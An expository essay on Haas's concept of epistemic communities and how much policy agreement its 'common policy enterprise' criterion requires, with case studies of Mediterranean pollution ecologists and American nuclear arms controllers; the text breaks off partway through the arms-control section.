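# How specific a shared policy enterprise must be for experts to count as an epistemic community

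## The criterion and how strictly it can be read

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a "common policy enterprise". Political scientists use the term to explain how specialists influence government policy, especially on technical questions that several states have to settle together. They have applied it to environmental scientists, central bankers, legal scholars and arms control experts, among many others.

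The commonly cited definition of an epistemic community comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas never said how specific a common policy enterprise must be. Experts who agree that some outcome would be terrible but disagree about every means of preventing it could be said to share an enterprise, and so could experts who agree on the text of a treaty. Whether the first group counts affects how the concept applies to many bodies of experts, including today's AI safety researchers.

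### Why governments turn to experts

Haas asked how governments decide what they want when they do not understand the problem. Most theories of international relations at the time explained cooperation between states by the distribution of power or pressure from domestic groups, and assumed that a state's interests were clear. Haas thought this assumption poorly described ministers facing, say, a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Government work had also become more technical. Haas cites figures of roughly 12 ministries per country around 1950 and nearly 18 by 1975, with a growing number of specialists on staff.

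Haas's explanation runs from uncertainty through interpretation to institutionalization. When a government's success depends on what other governments choose, and it can foresee only some of the consequences of its own choices, it needs someone to describe the physical or social process at work and the likely result of intervening in it. Raw data and guesses about its rivals are not enough. Officials tend to stick to old habits until these fail, so it often takes a crisis before experts can supply this interpretation. Experts who win posts in ministries and international secretariats make their view part of how these bodies work, so cooperation can continue after the balance of power that once sustained it has shifted. Haas accepted that leaders do not always consult experts in good faith. Some want cover for a policy they have already chosen, or somebody to blame if it goes wrong.

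In a remark that bears directly on the policy enterprise, Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into contending factions, politics tends to settle the issue and technical merit counts for less. On this account, expert influence depends on a degree of unity, but Haas does not say what the experts have to be united about.

### The four criteria

Members of an epistemic community share four things. Each can be illustrated with an invented group of physicians and microbiologists who study antibiotic resistance, the process by which bacteria become able to survive drugs that used to kill them.

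- Principled beliefs are the values that give members a reason to act. The physicians think it wrong for today's patients to use up drugs that later patients will need.
- Causal beliefs concern what produces the problem and what a given policy would do about it. The group holds that heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistant strains.
- Notions of validity are standards, set within the group, for judging claims in its field. The group accepts laboratory tests and hospital surveillance data, and discounts one doctor's impressions.
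- A common policy enterprise is a set of common practices that members direct at a set of problems. The group tracks resistance, writes guidance on prescribing and advises health ministries.

The illustration of the policy enterprise is loose because Haas's wording is loose. The policy enterprise also overlaps with the causal beliefs in his definition, which members use to work out the links "between possible policy actions and desired outcomes". Experts who fully share such beliefs will agree on much of what a ban or a tax would do. The policy enterprise could then mean little more than acting on those beliefs, or it could mean also agreeing on which of the workable policies to back.

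### Passages that fit a loose agreement

Haas introduces the policy enterprise on the third page of his article as "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems". Members direct their professional competence at these problems, "presumably out of the conviction" that human welfare will benefit. Read literally, this covers any group whose members work on the same problems in similar ways. It doesn't mention a policy that members favour, and its only aim, improving human welfare, is one that no expert group would reject. Haas also presumes that members have this aim and does not make it a test.

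A remark on the last page of the article fits this literal version best. Haas writes that members of other knowledge-based groups, such as a discipline, a profession or a coalition of bureaucrats, may share criteria of validity and a policy enterprise, but that members of an epistemic community also share principled and causal beliefs. If an entire profession can have a policy enterprise, the enterprise cannot contain much policy. Physicians as a profession treat patients and advise health ministries, but they have never agreed on how a country should pay for medicine.

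Haas's advice on method, one page earlier, does not include checking for a policy enterprise. He tells researchers to identify the members, determine their principled and causal beliefs, follow their activities, show their influence on decision makers, work out which other outcomes that influence closed off, and consider rival explanations. For disciplines that use equations, he suggests distinguishing members from non-members by whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. Two experts with opposite views of a treaty could both pass that test. The omission of the enterprise is weak evidence, since Haas may have expected researchers to find it when they followed the members' activities.

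Haas also allows for disagreement, writing on page 18 that members may engage in "internal and often intense debates" when new information arrives. These debates concern the knowledge base and end in refined ideas and a new consensus. He does not say that a community can hold two opposed policies indefinitely. Still, if a community can survive a serious dispute over its own evidence, it would be odd to require its members to agree on the numbers and dates in a draft agreement.

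### Passages that fit a tighter one

The best evidence for a more demanding reading is a remark about economists on page 19. Haas writes that economists as a whole form a profession, but that a subgroup such as the Keynesians, who hold that governments should manage total demand in the economy, may form an epistemic community and contribute systematically to a "concrete set of projects" that reflects their views. Projects are more than common practices, because people design them, argue for them and try to get governments to adopt them. The word "concrete" might even suggest that members agree on particular measures, but a person can contribute to a set of projects without backing every one.

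On the next page Haas attributes members' solidarity partly to their reluctance to deal with policy agendas outside their common enterprise, or to invoke policies based on explanations they reject. Even the literal version excludes some agendas, since a group that works on antibiotic resistance does not work on road safety. But Haas is explaining what keeps members together when others give them reasons to drift, and indifference to road safety would not do that. Refusing to join a plan that relies on inventing new drugs and does nothing about prescribing might, and such a refusal seems to reflect agreement on a general approach.

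Other phrases support the same reading, but less strongly. Haas expects states to converge on behaviour that reflects the community's "causal beliefs and policy preferences". He treats cross-border collaboration among people who have "common policy agendas" but no material interest binding them as a strong sign of a transnational community. A group with preferences and an agenda has to favour some policies over others.

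Haas's definition does not seem to require that members agree on a particular measure. He lists "proposing specific policies" among the things that epistemic communities do. But when he surveys the special issue, which covers five such communities and two groups that merely resemble them, he singles out the whaling and ozone cases as ones where the community also identified specific policies for states to adopt. If the definition required a common measure, every community would have one and there would be little reason to single out two. Haas also describes situations in which leaders have already chosen a policy and want experts only to work out its details. The level of detail at which a community works is therefore a poor guide to what its members had to agree on beforehand.

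A footnote to Haas's definition collects phrases that came up while the contributors were preparing the special issue, among them "a policy project drawing on shared values, shared causal beliefs" and shared ways of speaking. A project is something people try to carry out, which suggests that members share at least a common approach. Haas then states that he kept these phrases out of the formal definition and offers them only to evoke further associations. This could mean that he decided against requiring so much, or equally that he thought "project" and "enterprise" were so close in meaning that he didn't need to choose between them.

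The other gloss appears on page 18, where Haas puts "common interests" in brackets after "common policy enterprise". Interests are looser than projects, because two people with the same interest in an outcome may disagree about every way of achieving it. Two pages later he says the members' shared interests rest on "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment", which again describes an aim. This gloss therefore fits agreement on a broad goal.

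Haas's remarks are most clearly in tension over professions. On the last page, he allows that a whole profession may have a policy enterprise. On page 19, he treats economists in general as merely a profession, which needs something like Keynesian beliefs to produce a concrete set of projects. The easiest way to reconcile these statements is to suppose that the enterprise has little content of its own and that shared values and causal beliefs supply it. On this reading, the physicians' common practices become a programme because they agree on why drugs stop working and on whose health is at stake.

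Other parts of the article fit this solution. Haas claims that members who met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs would withdraw from the policy debate, which an interest group would not do, so on this view the policy depends on the beliefs. He also counts several groups of natural scientists only as allies of the ecologists who worked on pollution in the Mediterranean, because they shared some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns but not the full set of beliefs. However, the solution does not set a minimum for how specific the policy must be. Two groups could each agree completely on values and causal beliefs, yet one group's beliefs might single out a measure while the other's left ten open.

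### How later scholars have taken it

Scholars who use the concept have mostly restated the criterion without saying how specific the shared enterprise must be. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, describes epistemic communities as networks of experts who persuade others of their "shared causal beliefs and policy goals". Cross adds that the goals must derive from the members' expert knowledge, or the members lose their authority with the officials they advise. The word "goals" suggests agreement on ends, but Cross's examples include experts who persuaded governments to bring trade in services into a trade agreement, which is much more specific than an end.

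Cross also provides an objection to the literal version. The international relations scholars Emanuel Adler and Vincent Pouliot have proposed treating epistemic communities as one kind of "community of practice", a group whose members share a patterned way of doing things. Cross disagrees, arguing that members of a community of practice may not know that they share a practice, may have no common motive, may never deliberate together and need not have specific policy goals. If Haas's criterion requires only common practices, it does not distinguish an epistemic community from a community of practice. A defender of the literal version can answer that the other three criteria still distinguish them, since a community of practice need not share principled or causal beliefs. That is true, but it does not explain why Haas's phrase includes the word "policy".

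Few researchers have had to decide how strictly to read the criterion. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) counted 638 works that cite Haas's article and reports that studies rarely identify a community by all four criteria. Most studies use the term as a metaphor for any experts who give policy advice. In Dunlop's view, Haas distinguishes epistemic communities by their causal beliefs and notions of validity, and treats these as non-negotiable. Nobody has examined as carefully how the four criteria compare in importance. Cross reports that Dunlop had earlier made a similar complaint, that Haas leaves it unclear which criterion does most to explain what a community wants.

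Dunlop's chapter also gives a reason for caution about reading the criterion strictly. It cites a survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that the scientists' policy preferences varied with their country and their place on the left-right spectrum. Sharing a field of expertise therefore does not lead scientists to prefer the same policy.

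Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in internal cohesion, rather than simply existing or not, and hypothesizes that the more cohesive ones have more influence. Members may even start with substantive disagreements and overcome them through long acquaintance and shared professional norms. This approach is attractive and avoids many disputes over borderline cases. It still needs some account of what the members are cohesive about, because a group can agree on the danger without agreeing on the remedy.

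### The practice reading and four levels of agreement

Read literally, Haas's definition requires only that members work on the same problems in similar ways. This can be called the practice reading. Any stricter reading needs a scale of specificity, and *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall 1993) provides most of one.

Hall studied British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. To tell small changes from large ones, he divided a policy into its overarching goals, the instruments governments use to reach them, and the precise settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve the money troubles of the elderly, the instrument might be an old-age pension and the setting the level of benefit. In Hall's terms, first-order change alters only the settings, as when a chancellor makes adjustments in the annual budget. Second-order change replaces the instruments but keeps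 the goals, as when Britain introduced a new system of monetary control in 1971 and cash limits on public spending in 1976. Third-order change alters the settings, the instruments and the ranking of goals together. Hall's example is the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy, which he compares to the replacement of one scientific paradigm by another.

Hall was describing how governments change their policies over time, whereas the four levels used here describe how far a group of experts agrees at one moment. The levels were made for this comparison, and neither Haas nor Hall proposes them. They include policy direction, a level that Hall does not have, because wanting an outcome is far from favouring a particular measure, and experts often disagree about what lies between the two.

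*Ideas and Policy Change*, a later article in the journal *Governance*, criticizes Hall's account of how change comes about. It examined the statistical distribution of budget changes at three levels of aggregation and found the results so similar that a single process may produce all of Hall's orders of change. The criticism does not affect the four levels, which rely only on his distinction between an aim, a tool and a number.

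| Reading | What members must share | The antibiotic group |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Work on the same problems in similar ways | They track resistance and advise ministries |
| Goal | The outcome to reach or avoid | Antibiotics should go on working |
| Direction | The general approach | Use fewer antibiotics, above all on farms |
| Instrument | A particular measure | Ban antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed |
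| Setting | The numbers, dates and thresholds of the measure | The ban covers every antibiotic and starts next year |

On this scale, Haas's formal definition and his remark about knowledge-based groups support the practice reading, and "common interests" supports the goal reading. The Keynesian projects, the reluctance to take up outside agendas and the references to policy preferences support the direction reading. The article does not require agreement on an instrument, although Haas clearly expects some communities to reach it. Nothing in the article supports the setting reading.

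One weak point of the scale is that the level of a proposal depends partly on how one describes it. A ban on growth promoters is an instrument, but someone who treats "limits on farm use" as the instrument could call the ban a setting, with the limit at zero. A researcher therefore has to fix the description of each level before counting who agrees, and use the same description for every member.

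Second, agreement at a lower level does not always bring agreement at a higher one. An animal welfare campaigner might support the same ban in the hope of making crowded farms unprofitable, without caring much about resistance. The campaigner and the physicians would then agree on the instrument but not the goal. Haas's definition excludes the campaigner, who would not share the group's principled and causal beliefs and is only an ally. The levels measure a policy enterprise only among people who already share those beliefs.

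### Twenty experts

To illustrate the consequences, suppose the antibiotic group has 20 members, all recognised experts with the same values and standards of evidence. All 20 share the goal of keeping antibiotics effective. Of these, 17 agree on the direction, which is to use fewer of the drugs, while the other three would leave prescribing alone and spend public money on developing new ones. Nine of the 17 back a ban on growth promoters, five prefer a tax, and three want to require every farmer to get a vet's prescription. Of the nine who back the ban, four agree on its scope and starting date.

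Whether the 20 have a common policy enterprise depends on how specific it must be and how many members must agree. Haas writes "shared" and "common" but gives no proportion. The table uses three proportions: every member, more than half, and two fifths.

| Level required | Members who agree | All 20 | At least 11 | At least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 (100%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction | 17 (85%) | No | Yes | Yes |
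| Instrument | 9 (45%) | No | No | Yes |
| Setting | 4 (20%) | No | No | No |

On the direction reading, whether this group qualifies depends on whether three dissenters are too many. If a simple majority is enough, the group qualifies at the level of direction but not at the level of the instrument. If two of the five members who prefer a tax switched to supporting the ban, 11 members would back it, and the group would qualify at the level of the instrument too. So two people can agree on everything the members believe and still disagree about whether the group is an epistemic community, because one of them requires agreement at a more specific level or accepts a lower share.

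"Shared" in ordinary English suggests nearly everyone, which makes two fifths hard to defend as a standard. Observers still apply something like it when they mistake the most visible faction for the whole group. Counting members can also mislead, because some have more influence than others. Dunlop cites van Waarden and Drahos, who found a hierarchy in an epistemic community of legal scholars, where it mattered who said something as well as what was said. If the four members who agree on scope and date also sit on the committee that advises the minister, the minister will see far more agreement than the table shows.

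A researcher can also rescue a strict reading by shrinking the group, but then the criterion can never fail, because any small group that agrees on a number will satisfy it. All nine who back the ban agree on an instrument, and Haas's treatment of the Keynesians as a community within a profession gives some support for calling them a community of nine. By the same method, the four who agree on scope and date are a community of four. The temptation to shrink the group is greatest in historical work, where the researcher knows which policy won. Anyone who picks out the nine because the ban later became law will always find a united community behind the law. It is safer to draw the boundary by expertise, values and causal beliefs first, roughly as Haas's research steps do, and then measure policy agreement among everyone inside it.

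That order also shows why members disagree, which a count does not. Some of the 11 who do not back the ban may doubt that it would reduce resistance at all. They dispute a causal belief, so the group may fail Haas's definition before its policy enterprise is considered. Others may accept that the ban would work but think that it would be too hard on poor farmers, or that no parliament would pass it. They share the group's science but weigh the costs and the politics differently. The question of how specific the enterprise must be concerns this second kind of disagreement.

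## Mediterranean ecologists and pollution control

Haas developed the concept from a case in which disputes over causes are hard to separate from disputes over policy. In the 1970s a group of ecologists helped persuade the states around the Mediterranean to control pollution together. Haas described their influence in the article *Do regimes matter?* (1989) and at greater length in the book *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). He took the term "epistemic community" from the sociology of knowledge, where some writers used it broadly enough to include every scientist who trusts the scientific method. He argued that the ecologists' beliefs were much more specific than trust in that method.

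Haas's 1989 definition requires members to share "a belief in a common set of cause-and-effect relationships" and the values that policies on those relationships should serve, but not a policy enterprise. According to Frantzi, in *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness*, the 1990 book adds that members exchange ideas and solutions within a network and pursue the same political objectives. Haas made the "common policy enterprise" a separate criterion only in the 1992 article. He therefore first identified the Mediterranean group by its values and its view of causes, which makes the case useful for asking how much its members also agreed on policy.

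### From oil slicks to a regional plan

Officials in several coastal states began to worry about the Mediterranean between the late 1960s and 1974. They knew little about how polluted it was and concentrated on oil from ships because it was the most visible pollutant. Scientific meetings then drew attention to many other pollutants and showed that the most important sources were on land. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization prepared a draft treaty in 1974. Later that year the governments turned instead to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), a new agency that grew out of the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment. UNEP developed a broader plan with the help of 40 marine experts from the region.

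The governments adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975. It combined pollution monitoring and research, studies of coastal economic development, and a legal programme. The legal programme began with the Barcelona Convention of 1976, a framework treaty that lists the kinds of pollution to be tackled and leaves the rules to separate protocols. Two protocols accompanied it, one on dumping from ships and aircraft and one on cooperation after oil spills. A third, in 1980, covered pollution from land, including coastal outfalls, rivers, run-off and airborne pollutants.

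Eighteen countries were taking part when Haas wrote his article, and some had a history of conflict. A diplomatic incident at sea between Greece and Turkey strained the negotiations. Policymakers from many of the poorer countries had also at first opposed negotiating with richer states that they regarded as exploiters. Haas wanted to explain why such governments signed and then adopted similar and stronger controls at home.

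### Why an ecological view made the plan broad

The members of Haas's epistemic community worked in UNEP and in national environmental authorities. They came from various disciplines and were united by an ecological model of the sea, in which living things, water, sediment and human activity on the coast all affect one another.

The convention's definition of pollution fits this model. It covers any substance or energy that people introduce into the sea, "directly or indirectly", if it is likely to harm marine life, human health, fishing or water quality. This includes warm water from a power station and a pesticide that reaches the sea by river. Haas contrasts the definition with narrower ones that other disciplines favour.

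Someone who holds the ecological model and wants the sea to recover would want a broad programme that controls many pollutants from many sources. Kütting (2000), in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, describes the decline of posidonia, a sea grass on which much of the life in the eastern Mediterranean depends. Heavy metals and insecticides from the land, oil spills, fishing and tourism all damage it, so a treaty that dealt only with tankers would leave most of the causes in place. Contaminants also spread through the food chain, since a fish can take them up from several countries and pass them on to whoever eats it.

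Other marine scientists could reasonably want less. A specialist in oil pollution might be satisfied with rules for ships, and a microbiologist worried about bathers might care mainly about sewage outfalls. Neither needs a model of the whole sea to do good work or give useful advice. Kütting cites the geographer Baruch Boxer's finding that debris, oil films and smells were plain to see at the outset, but that scientists had not agreed on where the pollution came from or what to do about it.

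Some governments had their own reasons for wanting a narrower programme. France provided much of the money for the plan's research, and Haas found that it blocked funding for studies that might have weakened its position in the negotiations on land-based pollution, where states were arguing over which pollutants and which pathways to the sea to cover. The studies left unfinished in the first phase included work on sediments, atmospheric pathways and modelling the sea, all of which an ecologist would have wanted. The episode suggests that French officials, too, expected a wider account of the causes of pollution to lead to a wider treaty.

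### Allies who were not members

UNEP needed more than its own ecologists, because the region had few marine scientists and its southern shore had hardly any equipment. The first phase of its research programme, MED POL, ran from the mid-1970s to 1980 and mainly set up research centres, trained staff and made measurement methods compatible. Frantzi reports that UNEP sent most of the resources to the countries that needed them most.

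The plan drew support from many scientists who were not ecologists in Haas's sense. Haas's 1992 article distinguished such allies from members of the epistemic community. The director of a laboratory that received new instruments had a good reason to back the plan, whatever their view of the sea as a system. A chemist could support the protocol on land-based pollution simply because it covered mercury, and would have been just as happy with a protocol that covered nothing else.

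Counting every scientist behind the Barcelona Convention as a member would make Haas's community look much larger than it was. Defining the community by its members' beliefs is also risky. If a researcher decides that officials hold ecological beliefs because they support broad controls, the members will agree on broad controls by definition.

### Haas's evidence

Haas guards against that circularity by describing the beliefs separately from the policy. In the 1989 article he identifies the community by specific causal models and draws on ecological writing, such as Amos Hawley's *Human Ecology* (1950), and on histories of the discipline. In 1992 he advised researchers to look for members' beliefs in their early publications, testimony, speeches and interviews, which can show what people thought before a policy was proposed. Texts on ecology show what ecologists generally believe, but attributing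 those beliefs to a particular official in Cairo or Athens requires evidence about that person, so the individual sources matter most.

To show that the group had influence, Haas compared what three explanations would predict. Frantzi sets out the predictions from the book.

| Explanation | Which pollution the plan should cover | What the strength of cooperation should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| France, as the dominant state, led the others | Mainly pollutants that concerned France | French power |
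| Rich European states imposed their interests on poorer ones | Areas where European states had interests | European dominance |
| An epistemic community shaped what governments wanted | A broad range, following the experts' view | How involved the experts were in each government |

The first explanation failed because support for the plan grew, in France and in weaker states, after France had lost its dominant position. For example, France lost economic leverage over Algeria as its share of Algerian imports fell from 32 to 23 per cent and its share of Algerian exports from 22 to 13.4 per cent. The second explanation failed because the negotiations ended in a compromise that took account of both sides' interests.

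The comparison between countries is the strongest part of Haas's case. Countries where scientific experts were strong within the government became more deeply involved in the plan and joined its firmest supporters, while the reverse was true where experts were weak. His evidence on several coastal states includes French figures on environmental spending, reports of fish kills in Algeria and his own interviews with American aid officials in Alexandria. He also considered other possible reasons for stronger controls, such as public pressure. That cannot have mattered much in Israel, which had only four small environmental groups.

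Haas contrasts the Mediterranean with the United States, where ecologists had no access to the government's decision-making channels. In 1983, during the acid rain controversy, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a bilateral treaty, and the White House ignored him.

The presence of ecologists in a government may be a result of its policy rather than a cause, since a government that already cares about pollution is more likely to hire them. Haas answers that the plan itself gave the experts their standing and that they then turned their governments towards new objectives. This is plausible for countries where the plan paid for the laboratories and created the demand for advice, but less convincing for France, which had its own money and scientists.

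The plan's breadth is not strong evidence of the ecologists' influence. Ecologists would have produced a broad plan, but so might bargaining in which each government added something it wanted. The poorer states received training, equipment and studies of their economic development, which broadened the plan whatever anyone believed about ecology.

### Later tests and criticisms

Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, tested whether Haas's explanation still held once the Mediterranean Action Plan was running. They attempted a statistical analysis of MED POL's environmental data, examined the plan's policy documents and scientific publications, and interviewed scientists. They concluded that the theory explains how the plan was formed but not how it currently operates. So the later behaviour of governments under the plan is weak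 evidence of what the ecologists of the 1970s agreed on.

Kütting criticizes Haas and others for judging the plan by whether states cooperated rather than by whether the sea benefited. On her reading, the plan succeeded politically but brought no matching environmental improvement. The protocol on dumping did not cover the oil that tankers routinely discharge when loading and unloading, although oil was the main concern at the time. The 1980 protocol on land-based pollution listed substances but set no emission limits or deadlines. She also argues that policymakers did not act on the reports MED POL produced.

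Haas's main claim was about what governments did, so continued pollution would not refute it. He cited reports that the water was getting cleaner. He also noted that industry in the region grew from 1973 to 1984, at rates ranging from 1.4 per cent a year in France to 10.3 per cent in Egypt, which makes an industrial slump an unlikely reason for any improvement. But the data are too limited to show how much the plan achieved. Even in the official figures, measurements were grouped by area of the sea to avoid embarrassing individual states.

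Kütting's stronger objection to the claim of influence is that the lists of substances in the 1980 protocol came from European Community legislation and from the rules of the Paris Commission, which regulated pollution in the north-east Atlantic. If the plan's own scientists had little to do with the lists, they influenced the treaty's scope more than its contents. Frantzi also summarises the political scientist Jon Birger Skjærseth, who found that states had mixed motives for joining and that the European Union required much of their environmental legislation anyway. That complicates Haas's comparison, because a country's stronger controls might have resulted from EU requirements.

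Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer (2019), in *Still Saving the Mediterranean?*, reassessed cooperation in the region 40 years after the plan's launch. They regard both Haas's book and the concept of an epistemic community as still highly relevant, and report that scholars now apply the concept at every scale from local to global. They also describe the environment as a priority in the EU's relations with its Mediterranean neighbours since the 1990s, which fits Frantzi and Lovett's finding that something other than the original community now drives the plan. Plan Bleu (2018), the plan's own research centre in France, repeats Haas's account of how scientists helped create the plan, though this mostly shows how widely that account has been accepted. Haas's explanation has held up best for the plan's formation.

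### What the ecologists agreed on

The members shared the broad goal of protecting the Mediterranean from pollution. This goal did not distinguish them, because their allies shared it and every government that signed the convention professed it.

The ecologists also agreed on a policy direction: the coastal states should control many pollutants from all the main sources, on land and at sea, through a common regional programme. Many of the people they worked with did not want this, and I would put the group's agreement at this level of specificity. But the direction followed closely from the ecological model, so in this case requiring experts to agree on it adds little to requiring them to share causal beliefs. An expert who held the model and wanted a healthy sea would have had trouble defending a treaty that covered only tankers.

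The model implies that mercury from a river matters, but not whether a government should ban it, tax it or license its release. The members worked through a framework convention with protocols, and the 1980 protocol obliged states to ban or strictly limit certain substances. The lists of these substances came from elsewhere, so they are poor evidence of which measures the ecologists preferred. The protocol also left open whether states should rely on standards for coastal water quality or for discharges, and provided for the development of both.

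The plan had no agreed setting in its early years. In 1985 the governments adopted ten priority targets for the next decade but did not write them into the protocols. Specific emission and time limits for pollution from land came only with a programme that MED POL helped the countries design in 1997. The ecologists may still have agreed on numbers, because states can keep numbers out of a treaty even when their advisers agree on them. The disputes on record are mainly between governments, over which pollutants and pathways to cover, how strict the limits should be and when they should apply.

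## American nuclear arms controllers

Between the late 1950s and 1972, a loose group of American physicists, economists and strategists developed the idea that two hostile nuclear powers could make themselves safer by agreeing to limit their weapons. Like the Mediterranean ecologists, they shared a theory of causes, in their case about how a nuclear war might start. Their theory left more questions open than the ecologists' did, and they disagreed about missile defence, the size of American forces, nuclear tests and inspection. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, still counts them as an epistemic community. By his account, the American government adopted their ideas, Soviet experts took them up, and the two states then wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Adler calls the community "an aggregation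 of several factions" with common ground against various rivals, and offers the case as evidence on how much coherence an epistemic community requires.

Adler words the fourth criterion as "a common policy project", whereas Haas, in his introduction to the same special issue, kept the word "project" out of his formal definition. Adler's remark about factions suggests that he requires no more agreement on policy than Haas does, although "project" might imply that he requires more.

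### Disarmament, superiority and arms control

The first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons was to place the country's production of them under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, proposed this in June 1946 on the condition that other nations gave up making such weapons and opened their facilities to the same authority. The Soviet Union refused. Both governments went on proposing disarmament through the 1950s, increasingly for show. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading arms controller, told Congress in 1969 that the 1960s had begun with "fantasy and pretense" about general and complete disarmament.

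Other strategists wanted the United States to stay ahead. William Borden's book *There Will Be No Time* (1946) contained most of their case. Borden thought that nuclear weapons would reinforce the classic principles of strategy, that the two sides would aim at military installations and spare each other's cities, and that a country with good defences could win. Bernard Brodie argued the same year that the armed forces' chief purpose must now be to avert wars. Adler treats the heirs of these two views as rival expert communities, the two with the most influence on American nuclear policy. He gives a smaller part to others, such as the campaigners for total disarmament and for world government.

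| Approach | What makes nuclear war likely | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| General disarmament | Nations possess the weapons | Abolish them under international control |
| Superiority | The adversary doubts American strength | Build forces and defences that could win |
| Arms control | Either side could gain by striking first | Make both sides' forces secure and agree limits |

Advocates of all three approaches wanted to avoid nuclear war, although those who favored superiority also wanted to do well in one if it came. The three groups disagreed about what causes nuclear war, so Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs is enough to separate them without any test of policy.

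### Why vulnerable weapons are dangerous

The arms controllers' theory starts from deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and it can retaliate only with weapons that survive the attack. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases. His RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* extended this point to the nuclear balance as a whole, arguing that it was precarious and would last only with sustained effort, whereas most critics and defenders of Western policy assumed that general nuclear war was extremely unlikely.

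The next step was to apply the same reasoning to both sides at once. Suppose each of two countries could destroy the other's missiles by firing first. In a crisis, each has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too, even if neither wants a war. Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The United States therefore benefits when Soviet missiles are safe from American attack, because a Soviet leader who does not fear losing them can wait. "Stable deterrence" means that both sides can retaliate after any attack and neither gains by going first.

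Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who writes that most of the senior military officers thought such theories "odd" because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not target Soviet forces, or even defend its own cities.

The third idea is that a country can pursue its own security by making agreements with its enemy. The two sides must share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, but they do not have to trust or like each other. An agreement that makes first strikes less tempting serves that shared interest. Some steps need no treaty, because one side can take a precaution and wait for the other to respond. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, hoped that the military services might eventually support the approach, and judged that the revolution in thinking about arms control was "barely started".

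The theory conflicts most sharply with common sense on missile defence. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a first strike by either would destroy 90 per cent of the other's. One country then builds 80 interceptors, each able to stop one missile.

| Missiles fired at the defended country | Arrive without the defence | Arrive despite the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, in a surprise attack | 1,000 | 920 |
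| 100, the survivors of its own first strike | 100 | 20 |

The interceptors barely help a country that is attacked, but if it attacks first, they stop four fifths of the retaliation. Its rival will therefore see the defence as preparation for a first strike and may respond by arming. To land 100 missiles in retaliation, the rival now needs 180 to survive a first strike, so it must either own 1,800 missiles or protect its existing 1,000 better. The defence has cost both sides money and made a crisis more dangerous.

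The same reasoning favours defending missile silos, because interceptors that protect them increase the number of weapons that survive a first strike and so make deterrence more stable. The theory alone therefore does not imply a ban on missile defences. A ban follows only if one also believes that a defence of silos could easily grow into a defence of cities, or that it would not work well enough to be worth its cost, and people who accept the theory can disagree on both points.

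### The factions

Physicists were the oldest part of the group. Many had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project or radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and after the war they advised the armed forces through summer studies. One of these studies, Project Charles, recruited at least 20 physicists from MIT and concluded that the United States could and should promptly build a defence against Soviet bombers, so the physicists did not begin as opponents of defence.

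Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, was staff director of the Gaither study, a review of American defences for President Eisenhower in 1957. He said its conclusions changed his view and persuaded him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching the American effort. He then worked on disarmament as one of the original 18 members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up in the same year.

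The economists and mathematicians came largely through RAND and the universities. They brought game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and treated strategy in a formal, almost apolitical way that some critics found inhuman. They trusted mutual deterrence more than many of the physicists did and were less interested in eventually eliminating nuclear weapons.

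Other scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. They wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and met Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, an international series on science and world affairs that began in 1957. According to Adler, scientists who generally favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Schelling could therefore back a proposal as a way to live with nuclear weapons while the disarmers backed it as a step towards abolishing them.

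Contributors to the group's founding publication differed even more widely. *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, opened with a foreword by Wiesner and an essay by the mathematician Donald Brennan on the goals of the field. Other contributors included Edward Teller, a physicist who had led work on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned against a test ban, and Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist known for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament.

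The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*, a short history of the project, credits the issue with helping to create an intellectual framework for nuclear arms control and reports that Kennedy called it the "Bible" on the subject. It also sold very well for a specialist work. An enlarged edition of 20,000 copies in early 1961 sold out and needed a second printing. But contributing to the issue cannot be the test of membership in an epistemic community, because Teller, Fromm and Schelling worked on the same problem and agreed on little else. The practice reading requires only that they worked on the same problem, and even the goal reading would hardly exclude any of them.

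### What they disagreed about

Nuclear testing divided the experts early. Governments called scientists to Geneva in 1958 to study whether violations of a test ban could be detected, and many of the physicists on the Science Advisory Committee came to support a ban. The theory of stable deterrence gives only weak support for one, because ending tests does not protect missiles from attack. A physicist could want a ban to slow the development of new warheads or reduce fallout, while a strategist with the same theory of war could consider it minor.

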